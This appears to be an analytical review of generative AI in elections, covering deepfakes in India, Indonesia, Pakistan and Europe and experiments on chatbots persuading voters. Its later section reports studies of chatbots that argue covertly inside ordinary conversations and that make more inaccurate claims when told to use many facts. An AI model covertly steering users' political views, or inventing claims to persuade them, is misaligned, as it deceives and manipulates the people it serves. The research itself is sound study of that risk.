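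The study is more useful for the trend over time. The researchers used the same detectors for every year, so a constant false-alarm rate would raise all the years alike. They combined text and images into a score for each candidate. In congressional and state legislative races, the average score did not rise significantly from 2023 to 2024, but it did from 2024 to 2025. Among candidates for mayor, the rise came a year earlier. Part of the increase from 2024 to 2025 could reflect which states voted, because 44 states held regular legislative elections in 2024 and only two did in 2025, with some special elections elsewhere.

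### What the percentages are shares of

| Study | Who sent or posted the material | Counted out of | AI share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chauchard and Garimella (donated chats, 2024) | Anyone in the donors' groups | Images | 0.7% found, about 1.1% corrected |
| Garimella and Chauchard (earlier sample) | Anyone, if the message went viral | Viral messages of all types | About 1% |
| Kruschinski and Votta | German parties and candidates | Facebook and Instagram posts | 1.4% |
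| Geise and colleagues | Major German parties and youth wings | Instagram posts | About 3.8% |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | US candidates | Images, nearly all from X | 6.1% flagged |

The figures in the last column don't establish that AI was more common in German politics than in Indian politics, because nearly all of a German party's posts are political, while most images in an Indian family group are not. A closer Indian equivalent of the German 1.4% would be the AI share of political images, or of everything the BJP and its rivals posted publicly, but the table includes neither figure.

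A donated chat records what arrived on people's phones, so an image that reaches a hundred groups has many more chances to enter the data than one that stays in a single group. In a study of party accounts, however, a post counts once whether ten people see it or a million. This matters in Germany because far-right parties drew about seven times as many likes, comments and shares per post as centre-left ones, in a model that allowed for other differences. If we count each AfD post seven times and every other post once, the AI share rises from 1.4% to about 3.5%. This figure is rough, as the estimate of seven has a margin of error from 1.5 to 34. Still, AI probably made up a larger share of what Germans saw from parties than of what parties posted.

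Some counts of AI items come without a total for all election content. VigIA, a Brazilian monitoring project, recorded 920 AI items in 2026 and classified 554 of them (60%) as deepfakes. That percentage is a share of the items already identified as AI, not of everything Brazilians saw. The 920 items would be 0.9% of all election content if Brazilians posted 100,000 pieces, and 0.009% if they posted ten million. Lupa's fact-checkers counted 1,423 posts, also without a total. Brazil's labelling rule would make AI items easier to find if campaigns obeyed it, but it would not provide the total.

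The VigIA figure also looks very different from the Indian one, where under 4% of AI images were political. But VigIA monitors elections, so it won't record AI-generated good-morning pictures, and Brazilians may send as many of these as Indians do. The difference therefore doesn't show that Brazilians are more likely to use AI for politics.

The Uttar Pradesh data do support Stockwell's observation that AI-made falsehoods were few compared with ordinary ones. We don't have to assume that the European finding holds in the state, because Chauchard and Garimella looked there, in the kind of private groups that people feared most. Their result covers images in the spring and summer of 2024.

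To apply the Uttar Pradesh result to Tamil Nadu, Brazil or Indonesia, a researcher could estimate the AI share for each type of group and reweight by how common each type is there. In Uttar Pradesh, AI images were about twice as concentrated in religious and pro-BJP groups as the make-up of the sample would predict. As an illustration, assume the AI share is 2% in such groups and 1% in the rest. The overall share is then 1.1% if religious and pro-BJP groups carry 10% of all images, and 1.4% if they carry 40%. The mix of groups is therefore unlikely to make a large difference by itself. The bigger risk, which only local data can reveal, is that people in the same kind of group share more AI content elsewhere, perhaps because parties there produce more of it or the tools work better in their language.

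Data donation also has a selection problem, because people who let researchers copy their chats may differ from those who refuse. If members of the most aggressive party groups are the most reluctant to donate, adjusting the sample for age, caste and religion won't correct for that difference.

### Who uses AI

In Germany the AfD produced 53% of the AI posts. It did not lack money for photographers, so cost can't be the whole explanation. Several mainstream parties had signed an agreement to label AI content and avoid AI impersonations. Major parties other than the AfD labelled 37% of their AI visuals, compared with 4% for the AfD. Kruschinski and Votta suggest that parties outside such agreements had less reputation to lose. The creators in *Generative Propaganda* also worried about their reputations.

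AI posts drew 34% more interactions than other posts. Kruschinski and Votta conclude that major and minor parties gained equally, but their estimate is too imprecise to support this firmly. The estimated difference is close to zero, with a margin of error that runs from a 38% smaller gain for minor parties to a 65% larger one. The 34% figure also doesn't show that AI caused the extra interactions, since parties may use AI for their most provocative messages.

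In the US, incumbents scored about 20% lower than challengers on the measure of AI use, but the gap was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too small to call AI a challenger's technology. In South Africa, the German broadcaster DW reported that the new MK party, led by former president Jacob Zuma, itself spread the fake Trump endorsement, the most-shared AI item of the election.

India does not fit that pattern. Of the partisan AI images in the Uttar Pradesh groups, 84% favoured the BJP, which had governed the country for ten years. If about 1,500 images were AI-made and 3.1% of those were partisan, this percentage is based on fewer than fifty images, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to above 90%. The percentage also doesn't show who made the images. A devoted supporter with a free app could have made many of them.

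To say that AI gave the BJP an advantage, one would need to know what share of the partisan material made without AI also favoured the party. If that share was also around 84%, AI added only a little to an existing lead. Garimella argued in his early draft that the party's ability to distribute content matters more than how the content is made. Rest of World found administrators affiliated with the BJP running more than 400 WhatsApp groups in Mandi, a town of 26,000 people in Himachal Pradesh. That is at least one group for every 65 residents, and a rival with the same image generator but no groups could not match that reach.

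The German finding that outsiders and the far right use AI most should not be generalized to India, or even to the rest of Europe. The software is available to everyone, but whether politicians use it seems to depend on what they risk by doing so and whether they already have an audience. Those conditions differ between a party that other parties refuse to work with and one that runs the government.

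### Images that detectors miss

In the Uttar Pradesh study, Gemma caught 98% of test images from Stable Diffusion XL, a model from 2023, but only 49% of those from the more photorealistic FLUX.1. FLUX.1's developers released it in August, after the donations ended, so the lower rate matters little for the 2024 election, but it is very important for anyone repeating the study. If every AI image came from a model as hard to detect, a measured share of 0.7% would mean a true share of 1.4%.

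Such misses can hide growth. If the true share doubles from 1.1% to 2.2% while recall halves from 0.64 to 0.32, the detected share stays at 0.7%, and a researcher who skips the correction will report no change.

AI images in campaign posts are hard to detect even when the detector was trained on images from the same generator. In a published benchmark, the detector Sightengine gave an AI image a higher score than a real one in about 98% of random pairs. On Kruschinski and Votta's own validation set of 2,115 images, it missed about 30% of the AI images at the usual threshold of 0.5 and about 18% at the threshold of 0.1 that they adopted. Logos, slogans and edits added to an AI image may cause errors, and Sightengine may miss images from generators that are not in its training data. If it also missed 18% of the AI posts in the campaign, the German total was about 1,150 posts (1.7%) instead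 of 945.

AI use in Indian politics seems to have grown since 2024. Fact-checkers at Alt News examined seven AI-made images or videos in 2024 and 39 in 2025, and in ten of the 2025 cases parties, politicians or news media had spread the item as real. There is again no total to compare these counts with, and the fact-checkers may have started looking harder. But the American figures also rose between 2024 and 2025, and detectors that miss newer models would understate a rise. The 1.1% from Uttar Pradesh is a sound estimate for images in 2024 but probably too low for an Indian election held now.

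## Interviews and case reports on people who make campaign material

For *Generative Propaganda*, Madeleine Daepp of Microsoft Research and eight colleagues interviewed 72 people, 35 in Taiwan and 37 in India. They asked questions that a count of AI images in donated chats can't answer, such as why people made the images and why so few people used AI to deceive. They started with people recommended by experts and team members, then asked the interviewees for more names. The 55 interviews lasted 64 hours in total.

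In Taiwan, around the January 2024 election, the team interviewed only "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists, researchers and officials. In India, in the weeks after the vote, they also interviewed "creators", including political consultants, influencers, advertisers and founders of AI companies, so all the first-hand accounts of creators' motives come from India. Apparent differences between the two countries may just reflect who was interviewed.

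Daepp and colleagues sort AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks.

| | AI use is obvious | AI use is hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promotes the politician | "Soft fake": Narendra Modi's likeness on a dancing rapper | "Auth fake": a speech dubbed into another language with the speaker's permission |
| Attacks the politician | "Deep roast": two opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deep fake": a speech altered to include controversial statements |

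They use "deep fake" more narrowly than usual. The usual sense also covers the dubbed speech. A label or watermark can make the use of AI obvious, but more often the picture looks like a cartoon. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav told them he had made one candidate's image "more cartoony" on purpose. He said people who accepted the message did not care whether the picture was real.

### Why Indian creators avoided deception

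Creators who worked under their own names had a lot to lose. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, stopped making deepfakes for a while after a fake video of an actress caused a national scandal and Modi called for a ban. He later signed an ethics pledge with other makers and began watermarking his work. Balram Vishwakarma, who built a marketing business on a popular Instagram page, said his industry was small and nobody would hire him again if he deceived people.

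Among skilled or well-funded creators, Daepp and colleagues found little support for the rival explanation that deepfakes were too poor in quality, too costly or too hard to distribute. Technologists avoided the restrictions on commercial AI tools by running open-source models themselves, and campaigns could pay influencers to spread their material. Indian fact-checkers also noticed fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs after the company introduced a fee of one dollar a month. The amount would deter almost nobody, but paying it links a user to a bank account.

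The researchers also point out that sexual deepfakes and scam adverts spread widely in both countries, although their makers faced the same technical limits. The comparison with political fakes is imperfect, because a scammer can profit from one victim while a political fake has to persuade many voters. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about satisfied demand therefore still holds.

Fear of a lawsuit should also discourage cheapfakes, yet India had plenty of them. The two explanations probably apply to different people. A consultant avoids deception because he could lose clients, while an anonymous supporter puts a new caption on an old clip because it is free and works well enough.

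The interviews are better evidence about the consultant. People who talk to Microsoft researchers, often on the record, usually have a reputation to protect and a commercial reason to sound responsible. Several founders said they had refused "unethical" requests, so clients had made such requests. We don't know who took those jobs instead. Some people were willing to deceive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes synthetic videos from April 2024 in which two film actors seemed to endorse a party.

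How much fear of the law restrains people elsewhere depends on whom the law threatens. *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* (Shukla, 2024) reports that during the Indian campaign, police arrested one member from each of two opposition parties over a doctored video of the home minister, Amit Shah. VOA's *Pakistan's Electoral Laboratory Shows the Drawbacks and Incentives of AI Technology* reports that pro-government forces in Bangladesh used deepfakes against the opposition while its leaders were in prison. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that strict enforcement may restrain a government's opponents more than its supporters.

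If quality and cost have been the main limits on deceptive deepfakes, better software should bring more of them everywhere. If the main limits have been reputation and law, the growth should come mainly from anonymous accounts and foreign operations, which face little risk from either.

### Translation, variation and format

Indian and Taiwanese interviewees said AI saved work by translating messages, turning text into audio or video, and rewording the same post many times so that a paid campaign looked less coordinated.

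Translation helps most in countries where a campaign needs many languages. Suppose it costs *F* to devise a message and *c* to produce each version, and the campaign wants *L* languages in *M* formats. The total cost is

*F* + *L* × *M* × *c*.

In an invented example, *F* is $1,000, there are three formats, and AI cuts *c* from $100 to $5. With one language, the total falls from $1,300 to $1,015, a saving of 22%. With nine languages, it falls from $3,700 to $1,135, a saving of 69%. Nine languages is realistic for India, where Modi's party has used AI to voice his Hindi speeches in eight other languages, according to Schneier on Security.

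Not every country in the Global South shares this advantage. A Brazilian campaign needs little besides Portuguese, and Indonesian parties can reach most voters in the national language even though the country has hundreds of others. The EU has 24 official languages, but most parties campaign in one or two. A foreign operation aimed at the whole EU would save about as much on translation as a national party in India.

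AI still works less well in many smaller Indian languages, but even a rough translation can be good enough to use. Shrivastav, who comes from northern India, said he could now work anywhere in the country because local staff used ChatGPT to send him reports in broken but legible English. AI's language skills also help outsiders pass as locals in Taiwan, where mistakes in converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones had long exposed influence operations.

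Rewording is just as useful in a country with one language. Video probably matters more where many voters read with difficulty. Fact-checkers are poorly equipped to respond to it, since most of those in the study published text articles. These are practitioners' accounts, and nobody measured how many more voters the extra versions reached.

### Indonesia's cartoon general

Prabowo Subianto, a former special forces commander, had run for president twice as a fiery nationalist and lost. The army had dismissed him in the late 1990s amid allegations of human rights abuses, which he denies. For the 2024 election, his campaign presented him as *gemoy*, slang for cute and cuddly. Artists used the image generator Midjourney to draw him as a chubby-cheeked cartoon, which appeared on billboards and sweatshirts. Supporters could also use an app to place themselves in AI scenes beside him.

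Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024), based on 26 interviews, reported that TikTok posts with Prabowo's hashtag had about 19 billion views, or more than 90 per registered voter, though not every post contained the cartoon. A 19-year-old shopkeeper told Reuters that she would vote for him mainly because he was *gemoy*. In a January poll, more than 60% of Gen Z voters supported him, compared with 42% of millennials.

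The cartoon is only one possible explanation for that gap. The youngest voters also had no memory of Prabowo's military career, and his running mate was the 36-year-old son of a popular president. The shopkeeper's answer shows that the image appealed to someone, but not how many votes it won.

Ika Ningtyas, who coordinates fact-checking at the magazine *Tempo*, told Rappler that the cartoon was a new form of information manipulation. Nobody could take it for a photograph, so if it misled voters, it was about Prabowo's character, and fact-checkers had no false statement to correct. Chen reports in *AI 'resurrects' long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering* that Prabowo's party also used AI-made children in a television advert to get around a ban on children in campaigns. That came closer to ordinary deception, because some viewers might have thought the children were real,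 as a party spokesman conceded.

In January 2024 a deputy chairman of Golkar, a party that backed Prabowo, posted an AI-generated video in which Suharto, the dictator who ruled Indonesia for 32 years and died in 2008, urged people to vote for Golkar. The video drew more than 4.7 million views on X. Reuters notes that Golkar labelled the clips as AI-made. Critics still objected to the use of a dead man's face, and BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign* quotes a researcher at an election watchdog who wanted disclaimers on all AI campaign content.

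Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 14.5% of survey respondents believed the speech was authentic, despite the label and Suharto's death. Some may have taken it for an old recording, since Suharto had led Golkar's governments for decades.

The same survey is the best evidence on Indonesia's deceptive deepfakes. *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (Muhtadi and Wihardja, 2024) reports on face-to-face interviews with 2,020 voters in 34 provinces, nearly all of whom answered questions before the campaign and again in its last days. In the second round, interviewers showed everyone two fakes. One was a recording in which the party leader Surya Paloh seemed to scold Anies Baswedan, the candidate he supported. The other was a video of Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic, which would have impressed some Muslim voters.

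| Deepfake | Had already seen or heard it | Believed the event was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paloh scolds Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Prabowo speaks Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% |

Muhtadi and Wihardja call this exposure low, though 23.2% of Indonesia's electorate is about 47 million people, nearly as many as all the registered voters in the UK. Some respondents may have misremembered, and the belief figures include people who had not come across the fakes before the survey. Asking people whether a video is real also encourages them to doubt it, and those who called a clip doubtful had not necessarily recognised it as AI. Fulcrum's statement that 60–75% of respondents "could identify" deepfakes therefore overstates the result.

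People who favoured Anies before the campaign were less likely than others to believe the recording that embarrassed him. Supporters of Prabowo's rivals also seemed less likely to believe the Arabic speech, though this result was not statistically significant at the usual level. The researchers recorded these preferences in November, so the fakes can't have caused them.

These results partly support Stockwell's argument that deepfakes mostly appeal to people who already agree with them. Voters' loyalties were linked to whether they believed a deepfake, even in a country where few voters are attached to a party, but much less to whether they had come across one. Supporters of Anies were not measurably less likely to have come across the hostile recording, so it reached people it might have put off.

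The survey didn't measure whether either fake changed a vote, but the election result limits how much the Arabic speech could have mattered. Prabowo won about 58.6% of the vote and needed just over half to avoid a runoff. If 18.6% of voters had seen the video, it would have had to win him the votes of nearly half of them to prevent a runoff.

Indonesian fact-checkers saw little AI deception overall. Aribowo Sasmito, a co-founder of the fact-checking group Mafindo, told Reuters shortly before the vote that disinformation of all kinds had been limited compared with 2019. Some candidates featured in it more than others. *Social media and disinformation for candidates* (Subekti, Yusuf and colleagues, 2025) cites counts from June to November 2023 in which Anies featured in 27 of 71 election fact-checks by the news site Tirto and 17 of 30 by *Tempo*. It also cites a government tally of 2,882 pieces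 of election disinformation, all on public platforms such as Facebook and X and none from WhatsApp.

### Dead leaders in India and a jailed one in Pakistan

In January 2024, an AI likeness of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, addressed his party's youth conference by video. Senthil Nayagam, who made the likeness, told Shukla that people from the film industry had first approached him about a private book launch. His company had previously recreated a dead singer's voice, and mourning families had asked him to do the same for their relatives. In February, a rival party posted an audio clip in the voice of J. Jayalalithaa, who died in 2016, asking people to support her successor.

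Voters knew both leaders were dead, so hardly anyone could think they had recently given these speeches. The parties had authorised the speeches, which the leaders themselves could no longer do. A revered leader's endorsement may still persuade people who know she never gave it.

Phone calls by conversational agents in a living representative's voice are harder to classify. The representative agrees to the call, but the voter may think the representative is calling personally. Jadoun, who showed Shukla a sample, considered these agents far more dangerous than deepfakes.

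Shukla cites an estimate that Indian parties would spend over $50 million on AI material in 2024, about 0.3% of total election spending of up to $16 billion. AI is also used openly outside India. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a figure of nearly $80 million for broadcasting AI adverts in the 2026 US election cycle, although airtime and production costs are not directly comparable.

In December 2023, the PTI, the party of Pakistan's jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, ended a five-hour online rally with a speech in his AI-cloned voice. Censors kept Khan off radio and television, and the party could not hold public rallies. Lawyers expanded a shorthand script that Khan had sent out, and the message drew over 4.5 million views, according to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023). VOA reports that the party first denied using AI, but DW, writing the day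 after the rally began, describes a caption that identified the voice as AI.

After the February election, the PTI released another AI speech, in which Khan claimed a two-thirds majority. The use of his voice was legitimate because he had consented to it, but the claim was at least contested. *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now* (Sloan, 2024) reports that his party had won a plurality but not a majority. The party disputed the official count.

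Someone else made a fake clip of Khan telling his supporters to boycott the vote. It drew over 175,000 views, far fewer than the authorised speech. Khan was in prison, so voters could not easily hear him deny it. Business Recorder's *Fractious Pakistan poll fertile ground for disinformation* describes similar false boycott calls that named both main parties. Observers saw these as attempts to reduce turnout.

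### Far-right imagery in Europe

European parties also used AI openly in 2024, but mostly for a different kind of message. For *Artificial Elections*, Romano, Schueler and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and official accounts of 38 French parties and coalitions in May and June. They found 51 posts that used 25 distinct AI images. The far-right party Reconquête published 33 of the posts, Les Patriotes nine and National Rally seven, while two other parties published one each. Many showed immigration or crime as a threat to France. Others blamed Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

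None of the posts had an AI label, although the European code of conduct for the election allowed AI content only if it was clearly labelled. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) reports that the far-right coalition Identity and Democracy used unlabelled AI imagery even though it had signed the code. Schueler told Euronews (2024) that the average user could clearly see that many of the images were artificial, so the missing labels don't necessarily mean that voters were fooled.

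In 2025, Italy's League went further by illustrating real news stories about migrants and Muslims with AI pictures of the people involved, often pixelating the invented faces as if to protect someone's privacy, according to EDMO's *How the European far-right is using AI-generated content to engage voters*. When people complained, the party replied that the images were based on facts. Although the faces belonged to no real person, this was deception, because the pixelation made the pictures look like genuine news photographs.

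In these cases, the Asian parties mostly used AI to make voters feel closer to a leader, while the European far right used it to make a threat seem more immediate. But AI content also spread some of the anti-Muslim rhetoric in Modi's campaign, according to Schneier on Security. Case reports can't show how common either use was.

### Campaigning or interference

Whether a case is interference depends on deception, intimidation or hidden sponsorship, not on the software.

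| Case | Who published it | Could people tell it was AI? | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prabowo cartoon | His campaign | Yes | Campaigning |
| Suharto video | Golkar | Labelled, but some believed it | Campaigning |
| Scolding of Anies; fake Khan boycott | Unclear | No | Interference |
| Prabowo's Arabic speech | Unclear | Often not | Interference if its maker meant people to believe it |
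| AI calls to Indian voters | Parties and their contractors | Often unclear | Depends on what voters were told |
| French far-right images | Parties | Mostly | Campaigning, without the labels the code required |
| League's invented suspects | The party | Often not | Deceptive, even though the sponsor was open |

The Arabic speech also shows a gap in Daepp and colleagues' taxonomy. It was flattering and hidden, but it was not an "auth fake" if Prabowo hadn't approved it. A search limited to attacks would have missed the speech, although more respondents believed it than believed the hostile recording.

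"Deceptive deepfake" therefore describes some of what voters outside Europe encountered, including two fakes that each reached tens of millions of Indonesians. It doesn't cover Prabowo's cartoon, the AI recreation of Karunanidhi, Khan's authorised speech or much of the European far right's imagery. In transportability terms, these are different treatments from deceptive deepfakes, so even if the European findings on deceptive deepfakes held exactly in Indonesia, they wouldn't show whether the cartoon won Prabowo votes. To find out, researchers would have had to show the cartoon to some voters and an ordinary photograph to others, then compare their choices.

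## Experiments on whether AI persuades voters

Most experiments on AI and voters have tested conversations with chatbots, which are very different from a cartoon on a billboard or a fake video. Typically, a paid volunteer spends several minutes typing to a chatbot that argues for a candidate or a policy, while someone in a WhatsApp group may see a deepfake for ten seconds among unrelated messages. The Turing researchers studied deepfakes and similar content, so a large effect from chatbots would not contradict their finding. One team ran nearly the same chatbot experiment before elections in three countries, which is close to a direct test of whether AI persuasion carries over from one electorate to another.

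### The same experiment before three elections

In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues asked people to rate their preference between two leading candidates on a scale from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two, then asked for the rating again. According to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, the chatbot was given the person's initial preference and told to be respectful, rely on facts and build rapport. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations lasted about six minutes. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives as one reason the effects might differ in a real campaign.

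| | US, 2024 | Canada, 2025 | Poland, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | Kamala Harris, Donald Trump | Mark Carney, Pierre Poilievre | Rafał Trzaskowski, Karol Nawrocki |
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Time before the vote | About two months | Final week | Final two weeks |
| Shift among the other side's supporters | 3.9 points towards Harris; 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump | About 10 points | About 10 points |
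| Changed how they said they would vote | About 1 in 25 | About 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10 |

Accounts differ on how far the chatbot that argued for Trump shifted likely Harris voters. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, a Cornell University release, reports 1.5 points, while co-author Gabriela Czarnek told Science in Poland that it was 2.3. The figures on voting intentions come from senior author David Rand, quoted in The Star's *Studies* (2025). Someone whose rating of a candidate moves from 20 to 30 still prefers the same candidate, so a ten-point shift in ratings does not mean that 10% of people changed sides. About one in ten Canadians and Poles did change their stated vote, but the similarity between the two numbers is partly a coincidence.

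Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect remained a month later. The effect was unusually durable for an experiment of this kind, but this doesn't show how much of the larger Canadian and Polish shifts lasted.

The chatbots relied heavily on facts and figures. When the researchers stopped them from citing any, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Most of the claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false ones in all three countries. Czarnek said in an interview for Radio Kraków's *AI w kampanii wyborczej. Czy politycy sięgną po chatboty?* that false claims made the chatbots neither more nor less persuasive.

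### Why Americans moved less

Czarnek attributes the smaller American effect to the party system. In her view, Americans are more polarised and more used to political messages, whereas more Poles and Canadians stand between the largest parties. She offered this explanation after the fact.

To illustrate this explanation with invented shares, suppose 80% of the Americans and 40% of the Poles were firmly attached to a party, and people with the same attachment responded alike in both countries. To produce average shifts of about 3 points in the US and 10 in Poland, the weakly attached would have to move by about 17 points and the firmly attached hardly at all. A gap that wide should be easy to see within the American sample alone. If weakly attached Americans moved by only 5 points, something besides the mix of voters must contribute to the difference between the two countries.

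Americans are also easier to persuade on some issues than on others. The study's largest shift came when about 500 people in Massachusetts talked to chatbots about a state ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. Smithsonian Magazine reports a shift of roughly 10 to 14 points. The results of the two American experiments therefore differed from each other by at least as much as the US results differed from Poland's.

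Many Massachusetts voters had probably given the question little thought, while nearly every American had an opinion of Trump. Prior information may therefore matter as much as party attachment. If familiarity makes voters harder to persuade, the chatbots should have moved Canadians more when they discussed Carney, who had led his party for less than two months, than when they discussed Poilievre, who had led the opposition since 2022. They should also have moved Poles more when they discussed Nawrocki, who had never held elected office, than when they discussed Trzaskowski, who had run for president before.

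The two explanations lead to different predictions for Brazil. If party attachment matters more, Brazilians should respond more like Poles, because few of them have a lasting loyalty to a party. If familiarity matters more, the 2026 runoff should look more like the American election, because voters had known Lula for decades. An Indian campaign built around Modi would then also resemble the American case, for the same reason.

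### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study comes from the UK. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average persuasive conversation moved them by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 if they had initially disagreed.

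A model trained with ten times the computing power was only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Later training mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were about the same size differed by 3.5 points. Using a second model trained to choose the most persuasive of several possible replies raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as one of the GPT-4o versions. A party in Delhi or Jakarta could use this method without access to a leading company's best model.

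Telling the chatbot about the participant added less than half a point. This supports Simon and Altay's doubts about microtargeting, though the British chatbots had only people's opinions and personal characteristics, not records of welfare benefits like the ones Indian party workers used.

As in the *Nature* study, the most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts. It raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6 but lowered accuracy. A version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A chatbot that knows less about politics in an Indian state, or handles the local language badly, might run out of facts sooner. It could then become less persuasive or invent more claims, and the British results can't show which.

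Between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. (Rand gave The Star a rounder figure of about half.)

### Newer models, real petitions and suspicion of bias

Chatbots have become more persuasive relative to campaign videos. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 5,198 people and found it about as persuasive as a human campaign video. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested newer models in the US. In August 2025, a chatbot conversation raised support for a pro-immigrant education policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. They also found that instructions to use facts made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, so the British finding does not hold for every model.

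The same study shows how an estimated effect can change from one sample to another. A technical fault kept participants from seeing the human video about the minimum wage, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate of 9.7 points from their earlier experiment. Reweighting it to match the new participants on ten traits reduced it to 5.9 points. Both samples were American, came from the same recruitment platform, and differed only slightly on those traits. If adjusting for small differences can remove two-fifths of an effect within one country, an unadjusted American or British figure is a very rough guide to the effect in India.

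Most of these studies measure what people say they think, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also measured what they did. Its 14,779 British participants, all adults, could sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

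This complicates Stockwell's point that people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. Those people may still need persuading to vote, and a party with a large base might gain more by getting supporters to the polls than by converting opponents. However, signing a petition online is easier than voting, and a conversation is very different from a deepfake.

Political attacks on AI companies could weaken chatbots' influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Some first read a warning that its training data favoured the party they opposed, alongside a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. The warning cut persuasion by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). Warned participants wrote more and argued back more, though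 the chatbot still changed many minds.

The warning relied on participants' dislike of the other party, so it might be less effective where party loyalties are weak. In their American data, DiGiuseppe and Robison found no sign that its effect depended on the strength of a person's partisanship, their trust in AI or their knowledge of the topic, but their sample may have been too small to detect moderate differences.

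In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) told 403 Americans that they were debating either an American or a Chinese chatbot. Both were GPT-4o, and the label did not change how persuasive it was. Voters outside the US may still care more about a chatbot's nationality than about its politics. Indians or Brazilians, for example, might react differently to a foreign chatbot during a dispute with its home country.

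### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and had registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for four weeks, then divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

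In one group, the chatbot looked for natural openings to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. The open conversation moved this vote by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by 1. The margin of error on the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect may have been zero. A more sensitive three-question index showed a small covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

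One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added economic news and suggested topics partway through. But rarity explains only part of the gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it had moved them as much as the open conversation did, the average effect would have been

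0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations.

The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. The covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open one, and a brief remark during a chat about household bills is easy to ignore. Participants also noticed something, as they rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it.

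Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect even smaller effects in a prominent election. They also gave the chatbot restrained instructions, and a company that trained a model specifically to persuade might produce larger effects.

### Seeing a deepfake in passing

A short remark from a chatbot resembles a forwarded video more than a nine-minute debate does, but watching a video doesn't require typing. The British study also tested an intermediate case, in which participants read a 200-word message written by AI. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% with another, which implies that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation in the US, although their studies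 were smaller. Even if the British figures are right, most of the effect doesn't require a conversation. People do have to read the message, though, and they are much more likely to do that on a survey page than in a busy group chat.

Experiments with political deepfakes have found more limited effects. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 people in the UK versions of a fake Barack Obama video. The video was more likely to leave them uncertain than to deceive them, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. Dobber and colleagues (2021), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, showed some of their 278 participants a deepfake in which a Dutch Christian Democrat seemed to joke about Christ. Those who saw it thought less of the politician but not, on average, of his party.

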